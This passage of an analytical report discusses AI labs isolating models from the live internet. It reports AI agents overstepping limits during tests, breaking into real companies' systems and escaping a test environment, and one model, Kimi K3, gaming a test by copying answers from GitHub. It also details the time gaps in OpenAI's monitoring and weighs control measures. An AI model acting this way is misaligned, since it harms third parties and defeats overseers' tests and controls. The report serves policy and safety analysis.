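Other developers have had incidents too. InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) reports that Meta's Muse Spark broke into another company's systems because of a mistake in a test. Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past the limits of a test environment and copied answers from GitHub. The French article adds that Google's Gemini hacked three companies. None of these reports describes Meta, Moonshot or Google making a change like OpenAI's, so an incident doesn't always lead to isolation.

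More incidents seem very likely, because developers run so many tests that even a rare configuration mistake will occasionally cause one. Anthropic examined over 141,000 test runs and found three in which Claude had broken into a real company, or about one in 47,000. In those cases, a testing partner had accidentally left the environment connected. The rate among connected runs must have been higher, since a run with no connection couldn't have reached anyone.

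Hundreds of researchers made a similar prediction in an open letter in October. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* lists 463 signatories from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and InfoCom later counted 499. The signatories warn that incidents will continue unless developers change their practices immediately, and that future ones will do far more damage. The letter doesn't estimate how likely a very serious incident is.

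The signatories want air-gapping to be the initial default for organisations that develop, test or deploy models with strong cyber abilities. Taken literally, this would cover customers' use of Astra as well as its training. That goes much further than anything OpenAI has done. The signatories also want an international body to set standards for methods that allow more access than an air gap, so they see isolation as a starting point.

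A law based on the letter would be the most direct way to increase isolation. It would also address part of Adler's objection, since a company would no longer bear the burden alone. But a national law would not bind foreign competitors. The French article reports a similar worry that pausing development could lose the United States its lead over China. Isolation should be less of a setback than a pause because work continues, but the worry would still make some governments reluctant to require it.

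No source here estimates how likely governments are to legally require developers to isolate models. The measures passed so far suggest that governments will ask for information and access first. An isolation rule looks unlikely soon unless an incident causes serious public harm. However, the June order shows that the US government can act quickly.

Cheaper offline environments would encourage isolation more gradually. OpenAI has already paid for its stored web and can reuse much of that work in later training runs. If it shared the tools, smaller developers might be able to train agents offline without building everything themselves. Better models could also help write simulated websites and look for holes in the boundary. OpenAI's decision to continue training this way suggests the cost is bearable, at least for a very large company.

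Cheaper simulations could make offline training normal without changing much about how companies deploy finished models. An agent can learn to buy shoes in a simulated shop, but it has to visit a real shop to buy them for a customer.

### What could bring the connections back

OpenAI has previously reversed a restriction after gathering better evidence of alignment. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI staff used for long-running tasks. The model failed in ways that the company's existing evaluations had missed, so OpenAI paused access. The company turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's alignment, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and gave users more control before restoring limited access.

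OpenAI could reconnect its training environments in the same way. The precedent is encouraging because OpenAI learned from actual failures and didn't restore full access all at once. But the new tests were based on failures the company had already seen. The post also came out the same month as the Hugging Face break-in, so good evidence about a model in one setting didn't prevent a serious failure in another.

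Better monitoring might let developers restore some connections sooner, but it would have to be faster. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting worrying activity. Staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so an agent could continue for up to an hour. That is long enough to do a lot of damage online, but the delay matters much less if the agent can't reach outside networks. A system that checks each action before it happens, like the one Anthropic uses internally, would be a better substitute for isolation, provided it rarely missed an attack.

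Competition could lead developers to reconnect their agents to the live internet without any improvement in safety. If a rival trained its agents on the live internet and they became noticeably better at web tasks, OpenAI would be under pressure to do the same. That pressure may be fairly weak now because OpenAI and Anthropic announced their restrictions within two weeks of each other, and there is no public evidence that offline training has made OpenAI's agents worse. OpenAI has tied reconnection to better safeguards, not to what its competitors do. But such commitments can change, as when Anthropic made its earlier promise to pause conditional on having a lead.

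The strongest competition may come from open-weight models, which nobody can disconnect. RUSI suggests that sudden losses of access, like the one in June, could encourage other countries to rely more on these models. If developers or governments kept the best closed models offline for long, some customers would probably connect open ones instead, which would be somewhat less capable but much harder to control.

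Reconnection will probably start with the evaluations that OpenAI says still need the live internet, since they are the hardest to reproduce offline and are small enough to watch closely.
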